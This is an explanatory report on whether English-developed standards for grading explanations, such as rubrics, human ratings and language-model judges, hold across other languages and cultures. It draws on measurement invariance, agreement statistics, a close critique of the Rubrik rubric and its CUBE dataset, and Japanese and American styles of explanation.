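# Do English-based standards for judging explanations hold in other languages and cultures?

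## What it means for a standard of explanation to transfer

An explanation is a text, or a set of cited evidence, that answers why something happened, why an answer is right, or why a system decided as it did. Teachers who grade explanations and companies that score the ones their AI systems produce both need a standard, an agreed way of telling a good explanation from a bad one. Most of the standards in use for AI were developed on English. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 collections of explanations that researchers use to train and test language systems, and knew of only one that was not in English. A standard transfers if it stays valid in a language or culture other than the one where it was developed.

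### One question, two good answers

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) gave two answers to the question of why blood circulates through the body. The first, "because the heart pumps the blood through the arteries," gives a mechanism, and the second, "to bring oxygen to every part of the body tissue," gives a function. Both are true, so a rater can't say which is the better explanation without first deciding what the reader wanted to know. A student nurse who has just listened to a heart valve probably wants the mechanism, while a child who asks what blood is for wants the function.

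On van Fraassen's account, a why-question has three parts: a topic (Adam ate the apple), a contrast class (the alternatives the asker has in mind) and a relevance relation (the kind of reason the asker wants). The wording usually gives only the topic. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple rather than the pear, or why he ate it rather than refusing it, and the listener has to tell from context which is meant. Context also affects how good an answer is. Van Fraassen graded an answer on how probable it is, how strongly it favors the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers, all in light of what the asker and audience already accept. The same answer can therefore earn different grades from different audiences without anyone being mistaken. Van Fraassen also doubted the value of combining these considerations into a single number, as a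 rubric's total score does.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that van Fraassen's theory allows anything to count as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out their objection that he put no limits on the relevance relation, so a believer in "astral influence" could explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the stars. The obvious reply is that accepted science belongs to the context and rules astrology out. Philosophers who wanted a full theory of explanation find that reply weak, but it is probably good enough for someone grading explanations. The reader's interests determine which question is being asked and what kind of reason would answer it, but not whether the heart pumps blood. A sensible standard has some criteria that should stay the same across readers and others that should vary with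 them, and most of the difficulty lies in telling which are which.

Research in psychology gives some idea of which parts of a standard of explanation might vary between cultures. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. When they explain, they pick one or two causes from a very large number and fit what they say to what they think the listener believes. Miller was writing about people in general, but culture could plausibly affect which alternative seems worth ruling out, which cause seems worth mentioning, and what goes without saying. He also complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is.

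### Ratings, rubrics and language-model judges

The oldest way to judge an explanation is to have a person read it and rate how clear, convincing or satisfying it is. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen earlier surveys and identified eleven usable groups of criteria, some about the model, some about the explanation and some about the user. Different authors used different names for the same criterion, and no survey gave a threshold at which an explanation counts as good enough, so there was no settled standard to transfer to other languages and cultures.

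A rubric is meant to fix this by writing down the criteria, sometimes with weights. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria weighted from −10 to +10.

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. The developer gives it the explanation and a rubric and asks for a grade, say from 1 to 5, or shows it two explanations and asks which is better. This is cheap enough to do on a large scale. For example, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) collected 1.07 million scores in 27 languages from four judges. Because the judge works from the rubric without a reference answer, it can also run in languages without annotated data. This is convenient but a little worrying, because results in those languages are hard to check. *Does the Judge Prefer English?*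 (2026) points out that a judge's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the language of presentation.

The instruments also depend on one another. Developers write rubrics for judges to apply, then check the judges against human ratings. If the human raters were all English speakers, a judge can pass that check and then apply those raters' preferences in every other language.

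### Convincing and accurate are different things

Raters who call an explanation of a model's decision "good" can mean that it is plausible, meaning it convinces people, or faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that researchers kept confusing the two. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. That may be the worst case, because the judge would trust the explanation when they shouldn't.

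An explanation can help people make better decisions without revealing anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that human judgment measures only plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to probe the model, for instance by deleting the words that the explanation marks as important and seeing whether the decision changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem.

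Transfer works differently for plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility depends on the reader, so a new reader may well judge the same explanation differently. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's processing, so the reader's culture should not affect it, although a model may process Hindi input differently from English input and so need a different explanation. Most evaluation focuses on plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations also favor plausibility because of how developers train the models. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) states that its rubric, Rubrik, does not test whether explanations are true. Even this careful, English-built rubric lets a rater mark down a justification whose evidence seems implausible, and that judgment may vary with the rater's language and culture.

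### Language, culture and institutions

"Non-English" covers at least three kinds of difference. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a patient in Buenos Aires, a doctor in Madrid or someone who looks after villagers' health in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. These people largely share a language, but not health beliefs, clinical norms or resources.

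Institutions also vary independently of language. Doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries draw on the same research about osteoporosis, but their guidelines differ. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about fifty other variables. A criterion that rewards naming the American calculator suits a patient in Boston but not one in Munich. Translating the criterion into German does not solve the problem, and even an English-speaking patient in Munich needs the German guideline.

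Some differences come from language alone. Models break text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Scores that depend on the probability of each token are therefore in different units across languages, a problem that *Lost in Translation* (2026) raises for measures of bias. If an explanation's score changes after translation, an experimenter needs further work to tell whether the cause was the wording, the assumed reader or the assumed health system.

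### Four claims inside "transfer"

Someone who says that a rubric transfers is making up to four claims.

1. The criteria mean the same thing in the new setting.
2. The criteria deserve the same weights.
3. Judges, human or machine, apply the criteria equally well.
4. Scores can be compared across groups.

A criterion can lose its meaning in another country even when it is translated perfectly. Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, studied answers on sexual and reproductive health for women in India and found that rubrics built around American practice marked down suitable advice. One answer on breastfeeding lost marks for leaving out US federal law, which would tell a woman in Boston her rights but doesn't apply to a woman in India.

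The criteria in a standard can keep their meaning in another language or culture even if their relative importance changes. For example, two groups of readers may agree that a medical explanation should give the mechanism and the next step, but disagree about which matters more.

Even with a flawless rubric, judging can fail because the judge reads the language badly. Developers do not always check for this. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) includes work in which nobody compared the judge's judgments with people's.

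Comparability is the claim people most often assume without noticing. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), every automatic evaluator tested gave significantly different average scores to different languages. The direction of the difference could also change with the task. Four reward models (models that developers train to score other models' output) scored Greek 1.23 standard deviations above their own average on chat and 0.69 below it on safety. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of five Greek explanations requires only a correct ranking within Greek, but claiming that a system explains things better in Greek than in English requires the two sets of scores to share a scale.

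### What psychologists mean by measurement invariance

Psychologists met this problem long ago, with questionnaires. Their name for the property they want is measurement invariance: people with the same true level of a trait should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives William Meredith's definition from 1993,

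F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the score, ξ the hidden trait and g the group. Once the trait is known, the group adds no information about the score.

Researchers usually fit a simple model to each item: score = intercept + loading × trait + noise. The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score for someone who is average on the trait. They then test three levels in order.

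Explanation quality can be treated as a trait, measured by criteria such as "clear about the cause" that raters grade from 1 to 5. In a hypothetical English case, an explanation of average quality scores 3 on this criterion (the intercept), and each additional unit of quality adds 1 point (the loading). Configural invariance, the lowest level, requires that the same criteria group together as signs of the same quality in both languages. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading in Japanese were 0.2, a much better explanation would score barely higher, and the criterion would be nearly useless there. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If the loadings were equal but the Japanese intercept were 2.5, Japanese explanations would score half a point lower than equally good English ones. Rankings within Japanese would be unaffected, but any comparison of average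 scores between the languages would be wrong.

According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, equal loadings are enough for comparing how a trait relates to other variables across countries. Establishing that two countries are on the same scale also requires equal intercepts, so the fourth claim, that scores are comparable, needs the strictest level.

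The other claims match the statistical levels less neatly. Having the same meaning corresponds roughly to having the same structure and equal loadings. A loading measures how closely a criterion tracks quality, while a weight is a decision about how much to count that criterion. A changed loading is therefore a good reason to reconsider a weight, but does not by itself require changing it. Judging has no level of its own, because the statistics treat the rubric and the judge as one instrument. If an intercept changes, the test cannot show whether the rubric or the judge caused the change. Finding out requires native raters using the same rubric.

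Translated instruments do not always pass tests of measurement invariance. In *Assessing the psychosocial work environment in the health care setting*, researchers tested French and Italian translations of an established questionnaire about working conditions and found that loadings differed across the language versions on 10 of 15 scales. This is less serious than it sounds, because the sample was large enough to make small differences statistically significant. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that psychologists rarely run these tests and report them poorly, and that violations are frequent.

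Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran a similar test on AI benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave about a hundred language models translated math problems in 11 languages and translated exam questions in 7. For each item, they estimated difficulty, which is roughly equivalent to an intercept, and discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones and is equivalent to a loading. They measured how closely the languages agreed in ranking the items, where 1 means identical rankings and values near 0 mean chance agreement. For the math problems, agreement was 0.54 on difficulty and only 0.19 on discrimination. The instability came from particular items rather than whole languages, and difficulty was more stable for science questions than for the rest. Because the questions have right answers and the test-takers are machines,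 these results are little direct evidence about explanations. But if the discrimination of a math problem survives translation this poorly, it would be surprising if that of a criterion like "clear about the cause" survived much better.

Christian Welzel, who created an index of "emancipative values", rejects strict invariance as a requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, builds on his index. In Sokolov's analysis, only one component of the index meets the requirement across countries. Even an invariant instrument may not measure the right thing.

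### The same verdict everywhere, or the right verdict here

A standard can meet the demand for cross-language consistency without meeting the demand for local validity, and vice versa. Cross-language consistency means that the same content gets the same verdict in every language. Local validity means that the standard rewards what competent local readers or experts regard as good.

Bui and colleagues found that medical benchmarks mostly assume the first. Two of them were built by translating a Spanish medical licensing exam into other languages and treating the Spanish physicians' answers as correct everywhere, without consulting physicians elsewhere. This approach has some justification, because a drug works the same way whatever language a patient speaks, and a model that gives Hindi speakers worse information than English speakers is failing them. The argument against it rests on the osteoporosis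 guideline.

Professionals have not settled this question either. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between consistency and adaptation to the culture. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany chose consistency, while 57% in the United States chose adaptation. The forced choice doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of medical content or bedside manner, and all three countries are rich and Western. Language models prompted to answer as medical professionals chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for actual medical professionals, which is a reason to be cautious about letting models decide this by default.

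Part of the conflict goes away once a question specifies the reader. If it says that the patient lives in Munich, the German guideline is the right basis for an answer in German, English or Turkish, and a judge can be both consistent and locally valid. But the text often doesn't say where the reader is, and the two demands conflict when the judge has to infer the country from the language. Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark that separates questions whose answers should stay fixed from those whose answers may vary.

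### Kappa, and what agreement leaves out

Checking a judge usually means counting how often it agrees with people. The raw count flatters the judge. Suppose a language-model judge and a native speaker each read 100 explanations and label them good or bad:

| | Native speaker: good | Native speaker: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 70 | 10 |
| Judge: bad | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, and each calls 80 good. But two raters who each said "good" 80% of the time at random would often agree as well. Both would say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both would say "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

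κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The table shows why the kappa of 0.375 is less misleading than the 80% agreement rate. The judge caught only 10 of the 20 explanations that the native speaker thought were bad. A judge that called every explanation good would also agree with the native speaker 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

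Kappa depends on what share of the explanations each rater calls good, as well as on how often the raters agree. If both raters had called half the explanations good, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. So a lower kappa in Tamil than in English may mean that the judge is worse in Tamil, or only that the mix of good and bad explanations is more lopsided.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. It then averages these shares across items and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often the raters as a whole use each label. If four out of five raters call an explanation good, six of the ten pairs agree, and the item scores 0.6. Researchers who study multilingual judges instead show one judge the same item in several languages and treat each language version as a separate rater. The result measures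 the judge's consistency across languages and can be calculated without involving native speakers.

A judge can be perfectly consistent across languages and still be wrong everywhere outside English. If it grades every explanation of fracture risk by the American guideline, its verdicts will match in all languages, but physicians in Munich will still have grounds to object. A model can also be equally accurate in two languages without being consistent. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes a model that is 60% accurate in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each, so it would be right in both languages on only 20% of the questions.

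Real judges' consistency across languages is also only loosely related to their accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that one judge had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 across languages on a set of exam questions and was right 56% of the time. On a set of story endings, its kappa was 0.24 and it was right 74% of the time. The tasks differ, so the two kappas are not strictly comparable, but anyone going by consistency alone would have trusted the judge more on the exam questions, where it was less often right.

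## A rubric for explanations built from English studies

Rubrik is a rubric for judging explanations on any task. Its designers recorded where each criterion came from, which makes it a useful case for studying whether English-based standards hold elsewhere. *Rubrik's Cube*, by Diana Galvan-Sosa, Gabrielle Gaudeau and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge and Tohoku universities, presents the rubric together with CUBE, a collection of about 26,000 explanations on which they tried it out. Teachers have long graded essays with rubrics, and the team wanted an equally systematic way to judge explanations written by language models.

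### Where the criteria came from

The team read research on text generation, machine translation, essay grading, linguistics and cognitive science, and listed the 26 names they found for qualities that people had looked for in explanations or argumentative writing. They dropped qualities that concern the inner workings of AI models, such as fidelity, and those they found too vague, such as clarity. Seven names remained, and they coined an eighth, "stance clarity". They say the studies behind these eight dimensions considered only English data.

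In some cases English is part of the definition. They adopted a definition of grammaticality based on whether a text complies with "the English standard usage and rules of grammar". For cohesion, they started from the classic book *Cohesion in English*, found its definition too theoretical, and took a simpler one from research on student writing. For conciseness, they looked at textbooks on college and scientific writing, then took their definition from a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions.

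Earlier lists of criteria had the same gap. None of the eleven groups of criteria that Löfström and colleagues identified concerns the language of an explanation or the culture of its reader. The closest is "explanation satisfaction", meaning how well users feel they understand the system, but it doesn't specify which users.

### Three types and eight dimensions

Rubrik sorts explanations into three types by their content. Each higher type has all the requirements of the one below it, plus others.

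| Type | Required components | Dimensions that make it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The decision and a reason for it | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | The above, plus evidence | The above, plus plausibility |
| Argument | The above, plus emotional appeals or qualifiers | The above, plus stance clarity |

Qualifiers are words like "presumably" and "undeniably" that show the writer's attitude. The three types draw partly on Aristotle's rhetoric. The team linked reasons to *logos*, evidence to *ethos* and emotional appeals to *pathos*. A commentary or justification is meant to help the reader understand a decision, and an argument to persuade.

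A grader answers yes or no to a question about each dimension:

- **Grammaticality:** is the text free of errors that get in the way of understanding?
- **Word choice:** does the language suit the task, audience and purpose, in well-formed sentences?
- **Cohesion:** does the text make good use of linking words such as "because" and "therefore"?
- **Conciseness:** is it free of sentences that the reader doesn't need?
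- **Appropriateness:** is it culturally appropriate, and what a reader would expect in this context?
- **Coherence:** do the ideas follow from one another?
- **Plausibility:** is the evidence believable, given the context and general knowledge?
- **Stance clarity:** is the writer's attitude clear?

Rubrik is for explanations of a choice among options, although it is presented as covering any task. Van Fraassen's answer that the heart pumps blood through the arteries names no choice, so it would fall into Rubrik's fourth category, "None", which is for incomplete explanations.

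### Scoring one explanation

A grader first specifies the task, audience and purpose. CUBE's stated audience was natural language processing researchers in a formal academic setting.

One of the rubric's own examples seems to answer a question about what a man in a short scene does next. The writer chooses answer C "because the man is on roller blades, not on a skateboard", and then continues: "Further, he is not talking to anyone and therefore cannot possibly 'continue speaking'." The scoring might go like this:

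1. The explanation names the decision (C) and gives a reason, so it is at least a commentary. If either were missing, the grader would record "None" and stop.
2. The grader checks the six dimensions of a commentary. The rubric offers this text as a model of cohesion, with its "Further" and "therefore". The sentences are correct and complete, nothing is repeated, and the ideas connect, so it passes the other five as well. It is now at least a good commentary.
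3. The roller blades are evidence from the scene, which makes the text a justification.
4. The evidence is plausible, since someone on roller blades isn't on a skateboard and someone who isn't talking can't continue to talk. It is at least a good justification.
5. "Possibly" strengthens "cannot", and Rubrik counts such boosters as qualifiers. That makes the text an argument.
6. The writer is plainly sure of the answer, so the result is a good argument.

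Only the verdict on cohesion comes from the rubric, and the rest is one reasonable interpretation. A grader who read "cannot possibly" as an ordinary way of saying "cannot" would rate the explanation as a good justification and no higher.

The rubric pairs this text with one that fails on cohesion. The second text gives the same two facts about the man, but joins them with "and" and "so" instead of "Further" and "therefore". That alone makes it a bad commentary, and the grader stops there without considering the evidence. This order of checks matters a great deal when the rubric is applied to other languages and cultures, because the dimensions most closely tied to a particular language come near the start. An explanation that fails one of them gets no credit for anything later, including good evidence.

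### The test on CUBE

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues collected explanations of answers to four kinds of multiple-choice question in English. The tasks were to pick the likeliest next event in a scene, name a logical fallacy, answer a question about a passage, and grade an essay as beginner, intermediate or advanced. The passages came from English exams and the essays from people learning English, so two of the four tasks were also about the English language.

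Four contractors and three professionals with experience in language assessment wrote 2,420 of the explanations, and six language models wrote the other 24,000. Two expert evaluators and OpenAI's model GPT-4o then applied Rubrik to 920 explanations of 80 questions. GPT-4o graded another 4,140 alone.

The human writers were not told who their readers would be. The team kept the rubric secret from them and asked only afterwards what audience they had in mind. Some had written for researchers or students and one for the general public, and one was frustrated by the lack of guidance. The graders still held every explanation to the standard of a formal academic setting, and GPT-4o's prompt specified adult, "English-proficient" readers. Some verdicts on word choice and appropriateness may therefore reflect a misunderstanding about the audience, even though everyone was working in English.

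The graders classed most explanations as justifications. Arguments were much more common for essay grading, the most subjective task, so comparisons across languages would need to use the same tasks. Few explanations were bad, and most of those were commentaries. Among the models' bad commentaries, about 97% of those from openly available models and 99% of those from closed models were not concise. They also violated the prompt's instruction not to just paraphrase the question. Among the explanations written by people, the contractors' bad ones tended to lack coherence, while the language professionals' bad ones tended to have poor grammar.

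### What the agreement figures mean

The two experts' agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual components and dimensions, where 1 is perfect. The team argued that kappa is poorly suited to nested categories, so it used its own metric instead, which gives partial credit. If one grader says "commentary" and the other says "justification", they count as 67% in agreement, because a justification contains everything in a commentary. "Commentary" and "argument" count as 50%. Partial credit is reasonable here, since graders who are one step apart disagree less than graders at opposite ends. But the metric doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance.

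The totals show how much this matters. They cover the two experts, GPT-4o and Command R+, a model from the company Cohere that the team also tried as a judge:

| Grader | None | Commentary | Justification | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 293 | 406 | 221 |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 264 | 229 | 422 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 107 | 685 | 114 |
| Command R+ | 4 | 20 | 894 | 2 |

Command R+ labeled 97% of the explanations as justifications and still reached 0.831 agreement with the experts. The experts' 0.86 agreement with each other is much less impressive when a model can come close to it by giving almost every explanation the same label.

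The experts' totals also differ a lot. One found 221 arguments and the other 422. These totals mean they chose different types for at least 206 of the 920 explanations, so their exact agreement on type was at most 78%, and Cohen's kappa was at most about 0.67. A kappa of 0.67 would be respectable, but the real figure could be much lower.

The team noticed the problem with Command R+ and added a second metric that penalizes a judge for overusing one label. GPT-4o scored highest on it (0.476) and Command R+ lowest (0.346), so the team made GPT-4o the third grader. But GPT-4o also used "justification" far more often than either expert did, and nobody checked its grading of the other 4,140 explanations.

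The custom metric shows that two expert readers of English seldom put the same explanation at opposite ends of the scale, but it can't show how much of their agreement was due to chance. The published figures are broken down by task, not by dimension, although a separate kappa for each yes-or-no question would be most useful for moving the rubric to another language. Someone who tried Rubrik in Hindi and got 0.83 would not know whether the graders had applied it or had just chosen "justification" every time. The rubric was tested only for agreement between graders, so there is no evidence that readers learn more from explanations that score well on it.

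### Which dimensions are tied to English

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues list their monolingual data as a limitation. They think the dimensions should "in principle" extend to other languages, but that some may change with a community's cultural heritage, literature and history. They add that the concept of an explanation may differ between linguistic communities, which could affect the types and components too. They do not say which dimensions are most likely to change. No study seems to have tested this, so this analysis relies on the wording of the rubric and its examples.

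Grammaticality, word choice and cohesion depend on the language. Grammaticality is the easiest of these to adapt. The English definition lists tense errors and wrong prepositions, which is little help with Mandarin, whose verbs have no tense endings, or with Finnish, which often uses case endings where English has prepositions. But competent speakers of Mandarin and Finnish can recognize ungrammatical sentences and write their own list of errors. Adapting the definition would be harder for a language with no agreed written standard, because the graders would first have to settle on one.

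For word choice, the rubric's bad example is written in clipped notes and its good example in full sentences. The preference for full sentences probably holds in academic writing in many languages, but writers in some languages have more to get right. Korean speakers choose a level of politeness through the verb ending of almost every sentence, so a clear explanation can still use the wrong level for its reader.

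A translator would naturally worry most about cohesion, because the rubric rewards visible linking words and languages differ in how many they need.

Mandarin writers often leave the link between two clauses unstated where English writers would use "because" or "if". A grader who applied the cohesion criterion literally would mark down natural Chinese explanations and reward ones that sound translated. The grader also couldn't call those natural explanations coherent, because Rubrik requires an explanation to be cohesive first.

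Conciseness, appropriateness, coherence and stance clarity depend more on the reader the grader has in mind. A sentence is redundant only if the reader already knows the information in it. In the rubric's bad example, the writer justifies an answer about a woman with a lawnmower by repeating the answer's description of what she does. That is useless to a grader who has just read the answer, but it might help someone who hadn't, or someone who expects an explanation to go through events in order. The main finding about the models, that they aren't concise, therefore partly reflects the reader the grader assumed.

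The appropriateness criterion transfers almost by definition, since graders apply whatever expectations hold locally. The rubric's bad example is an explanation that calls the context "slightly odd" in passing, which some readers might not mind. A criterion like this makes grades more valid locally but less consistent across languages.

Part of coherence should apply across languages and cultures. The rubric's bad example notes a lack of information about someone's science subjects and concludes that the person's liking for cheese is "implied and ambiguous", which makes no sense in any language. But coherence also covers how many steps a writer may skip, which depends on what the reader can fill in.

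Stance clarity rewards a firm opinion. A writer who calls an essay "undeniably" of a low level meets the standard, while one who calls an essay clearly low-level but says that the final section is "incredibly well written" does not. The second writer may be describing an uneven essay, and readers who value a balanced verdict would have good reason to object. Qualifiers are also a problem, because in some languages they are part of the grammar. Turkish has different past-tense endings for events the speaker witnessed and events the speaker heard about or inferred. If a grader counted those endings as qualifiers, many plain Turkish justifications would be classified as arguments.

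Plausibility seems to be the criterion that depends least on language or culture. The rubric's example of a bad explanation supports an answer about a character called Jack by saying that the writer is also called Jack and loves cheese for breakfast, which is poor evidence anywhere. But the criterion relies on "general world knowledge", which varies from place to place. One explanation in CUBE justifies its answer with the claim that "sucking from a hookah is a fairly ordinary activity", which a grader in Cairo would probably accept more readily than one in Ohio.

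Rubrik also doesn't weight its dimensions. An explanation that fails any one of them cannot be rated good, so a community that cared less about conciseness could not give it less weight without changing the scoring. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues allow users to adjust the conditions for a good explanation, and anyone using the rubric in another language or culture would probably need to.

### No sign of use outside English

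Searches of arXiv and the web found no later study that uses Rubrik, in English or any other language. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), which needed to judge explanations of culturally specific messages, used four yes-or-no criteria of its own. The claim that Rubrik works in other languages "in principle" therefore remains a guess, though a sensible one for some of its dimensions.

Others who build rubrics on English data are less optimistic. *REC-CBM* (2026) describes rubrics for grading short computer-science answers, argumentative essays and answers about stories. It states that using any of them in a new language means redeveloping the criteria and level descriptions with human involvement. Because these rubrics were written for particular benchmarks, a new subject or kind of response requires the same work, even in English. Rubrik is more general, so it might need less work, but its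 generality has been tested only on four English tasks.

### Newer criteria, similar raters

Fact-checking research gives a more recent picture of how people judge explanations. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called CLUE, which explains why a model is unsure about a claim by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The study is also a chapter of Jingyi Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which adds utility, or whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal, to the qualities worth measuring, alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

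In the fact-checking study, twelve people ranked sets of three explanations on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. Non-redundancy is close to Rubrik's conciseness, and consistency overlaps with its coherence. Rubrik has no counterpart to helpfulness, although "usefulness" was on its original list of 26. The study has no criterion for grammar or cultural fit. Researchers working in English have not settled on one standard that others could adopt.

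All the claims, evidence and explanations were in English, and all twelve raters were native English speakers from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. Sun and colleagues chose native speakers so that the raters would fully understand technical material, and they acknowledge that the results may not hold in other languages. In a companion experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), Greta Warren, Sun and colleagues had 208 native English speakers from the same six countries decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts. People who saw explanations in words rated them more helpful than people who saw only the verdict and a certainty figure (about 3.8 against 3.3 out of 5), but they were no better at telling when the system was right. A high helpfulness rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps, even among the readers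 it was designed for.

The twelve raters also barely agreed with one another. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters give the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. Of the 20 values, one for each of five criteria on four sets of explanations, 18 were below 0.16. The preference for CLUE is also less clear than it looks. Its explanations ranked first for overall quality 68% of the time, but two of the three explanations being ranked came from versions of CLUE, so random ranking would have given about 67%. The figure for helpfulness was slightly higher, at 73%.

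Low agreement like this makes transfer hard to study. If twelve Tamil speakers ranked Tamil explanations with a W of 0.05, that would not show that the criteria fail in Tamil, because native English speakers ranking English explanations agreed no more strongly on most of the same criteria.

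## How Japanese and American pupils explain the same story

English-language writing guides often advise putting the main point first. Someone drafting a rubric for explanations could easily turn that advice into the criterion "states the main reason first". Rubrik has no such criterion, but its graders might apply it without noticing when they judge whether an explanation is coherent. Japanese schools have tended to teach a different order.

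### Four pictures of John's day

For *Styles of Explanation in Japan and the United States* (2001), the sociologist Masako Watanabe gave elementary school pupils in both countries the same four pictures and compared their explanations. According to a University of Waikato blog post, the pupils were about 12, and the pictures showed a boy called John who plays video games late into the night, oversleeps, takes the wrong bus and reaches the baseball field to find someone else pitching. The pupils had to describe how John's day went.

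Japanese pupils strongly tended to tell the events in order. One of them covered the whole day in a single sentence, without using "because" or giving an opinion of the day. American pupils tended to give the result first and then identify causes. One began by saying that John had "a frustrating day", then said that too much gaming "caused a chain reaction of bad events". After giving this opinion, the pupil also told the events in order, from the video games to the late rising. The main difference is that readers of the American answer know from the start what the events are supposed to explain.

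Some of this difference may come from the question, since "How did John's day go?" is not quite a why-question, and telling the events in order is a sensible way to answer it. In van Fraassen's terms, the two groups may have been answering different questions. But the difference remained when Watanabe asked for reasons. American pupils picked out one immediate cause and dropped the other events, while Japanese pupils kept to the order of events. Japanese pupils ended with social or moral comments, and American pupils with factual information about cause and effect.

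The Japanese half of the result has held up. For *Developing Thinking Ability through Language Art Classes*, another researcher named Watanabe (2020) gave the same pictures to 50 education students at Tohoku Gakuin University in 2019. The great majority told the story in order, and they tended to lengthen it with imagined details. These adults were training to teach, so they may well pass the habit on to their pupils.

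French children don't fit a simple contrast between East and West. In *The Forms of Explanation in Japan, the United States, and France*, Masako Watanabe extended the research to ten elementary schools in Nagoya, New York and Lyon. French children mostly told the story in order, as the Japanese children did. When asked for a cause, they first gave an immediate one, as the American children did, but then went back over the earlier events or speculated about what might happen next.

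### What each classroom rewards

Watanabe also sat in on history lessons. Japanese teachers narrated the past as a long chain of events, linked by how historical figures felt, which the textbooks did not cover. They valued empathy most. American teachers started from an outcome and asked the class why it had happened. Facts that did not help explain the outcome dropped out of the discussion, and analysis was the ability that counted most. Watanabe found that teachers in Lyon wanted pupils to collect conflicting viewpoints, examine them critically and then unify them.

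Writing lessons in the two countries differed in a similar way. Sano (2023), in *How to write business documents*, draws on a 2004 book by Watanabe, which describes a pattern from Japanese teaching guides in which pupils write what they first thought, then the event that changed their mind, then what they think now. American pupils practiced choosing a form of writing to suit a purpose.

A pupil who did well in one of these classrooms could look weak in the other. An American teacher might think that a pupil who narrates the whole chain of events hasn't worked out which one mattered, while a Japanese teacher might think that a pupil who names only one cause hasn't understood what the people in the story went through. Watanabe warns that teachers in multicultural schools sometimes mistake this difference in style for a difference in ability. A rubric could lead to the same mistake on a much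 larger scale.

### Scoring the same story told two ways

Here is an invented version of John's day, told in order:

> John stayed up late playing a video game. The next morning he overslept, and then he got on the wrong bus. When he reached the field, another boy was already pitching. John must have felt sorry for letting his team down. I think he will go to bed earlier next time.

And here is one that starts with the outcome:

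> John lost his place as pitcher because he arrived late. He arrived late because he took the wrong bus.

A grader might score them like this:

| Criterion | Told in order | Outcome first |
|---|---|---|
| States the outcome first | Not met | Met |
| States the main reason first (if that is the late arrival) | Not met | Met |
| States the main reason first (if that is the video game) | Met | Not met |
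| Gives all the events that led to the outcome | Met | Not met |
| Considers how the people involved felt | Met | Not met |

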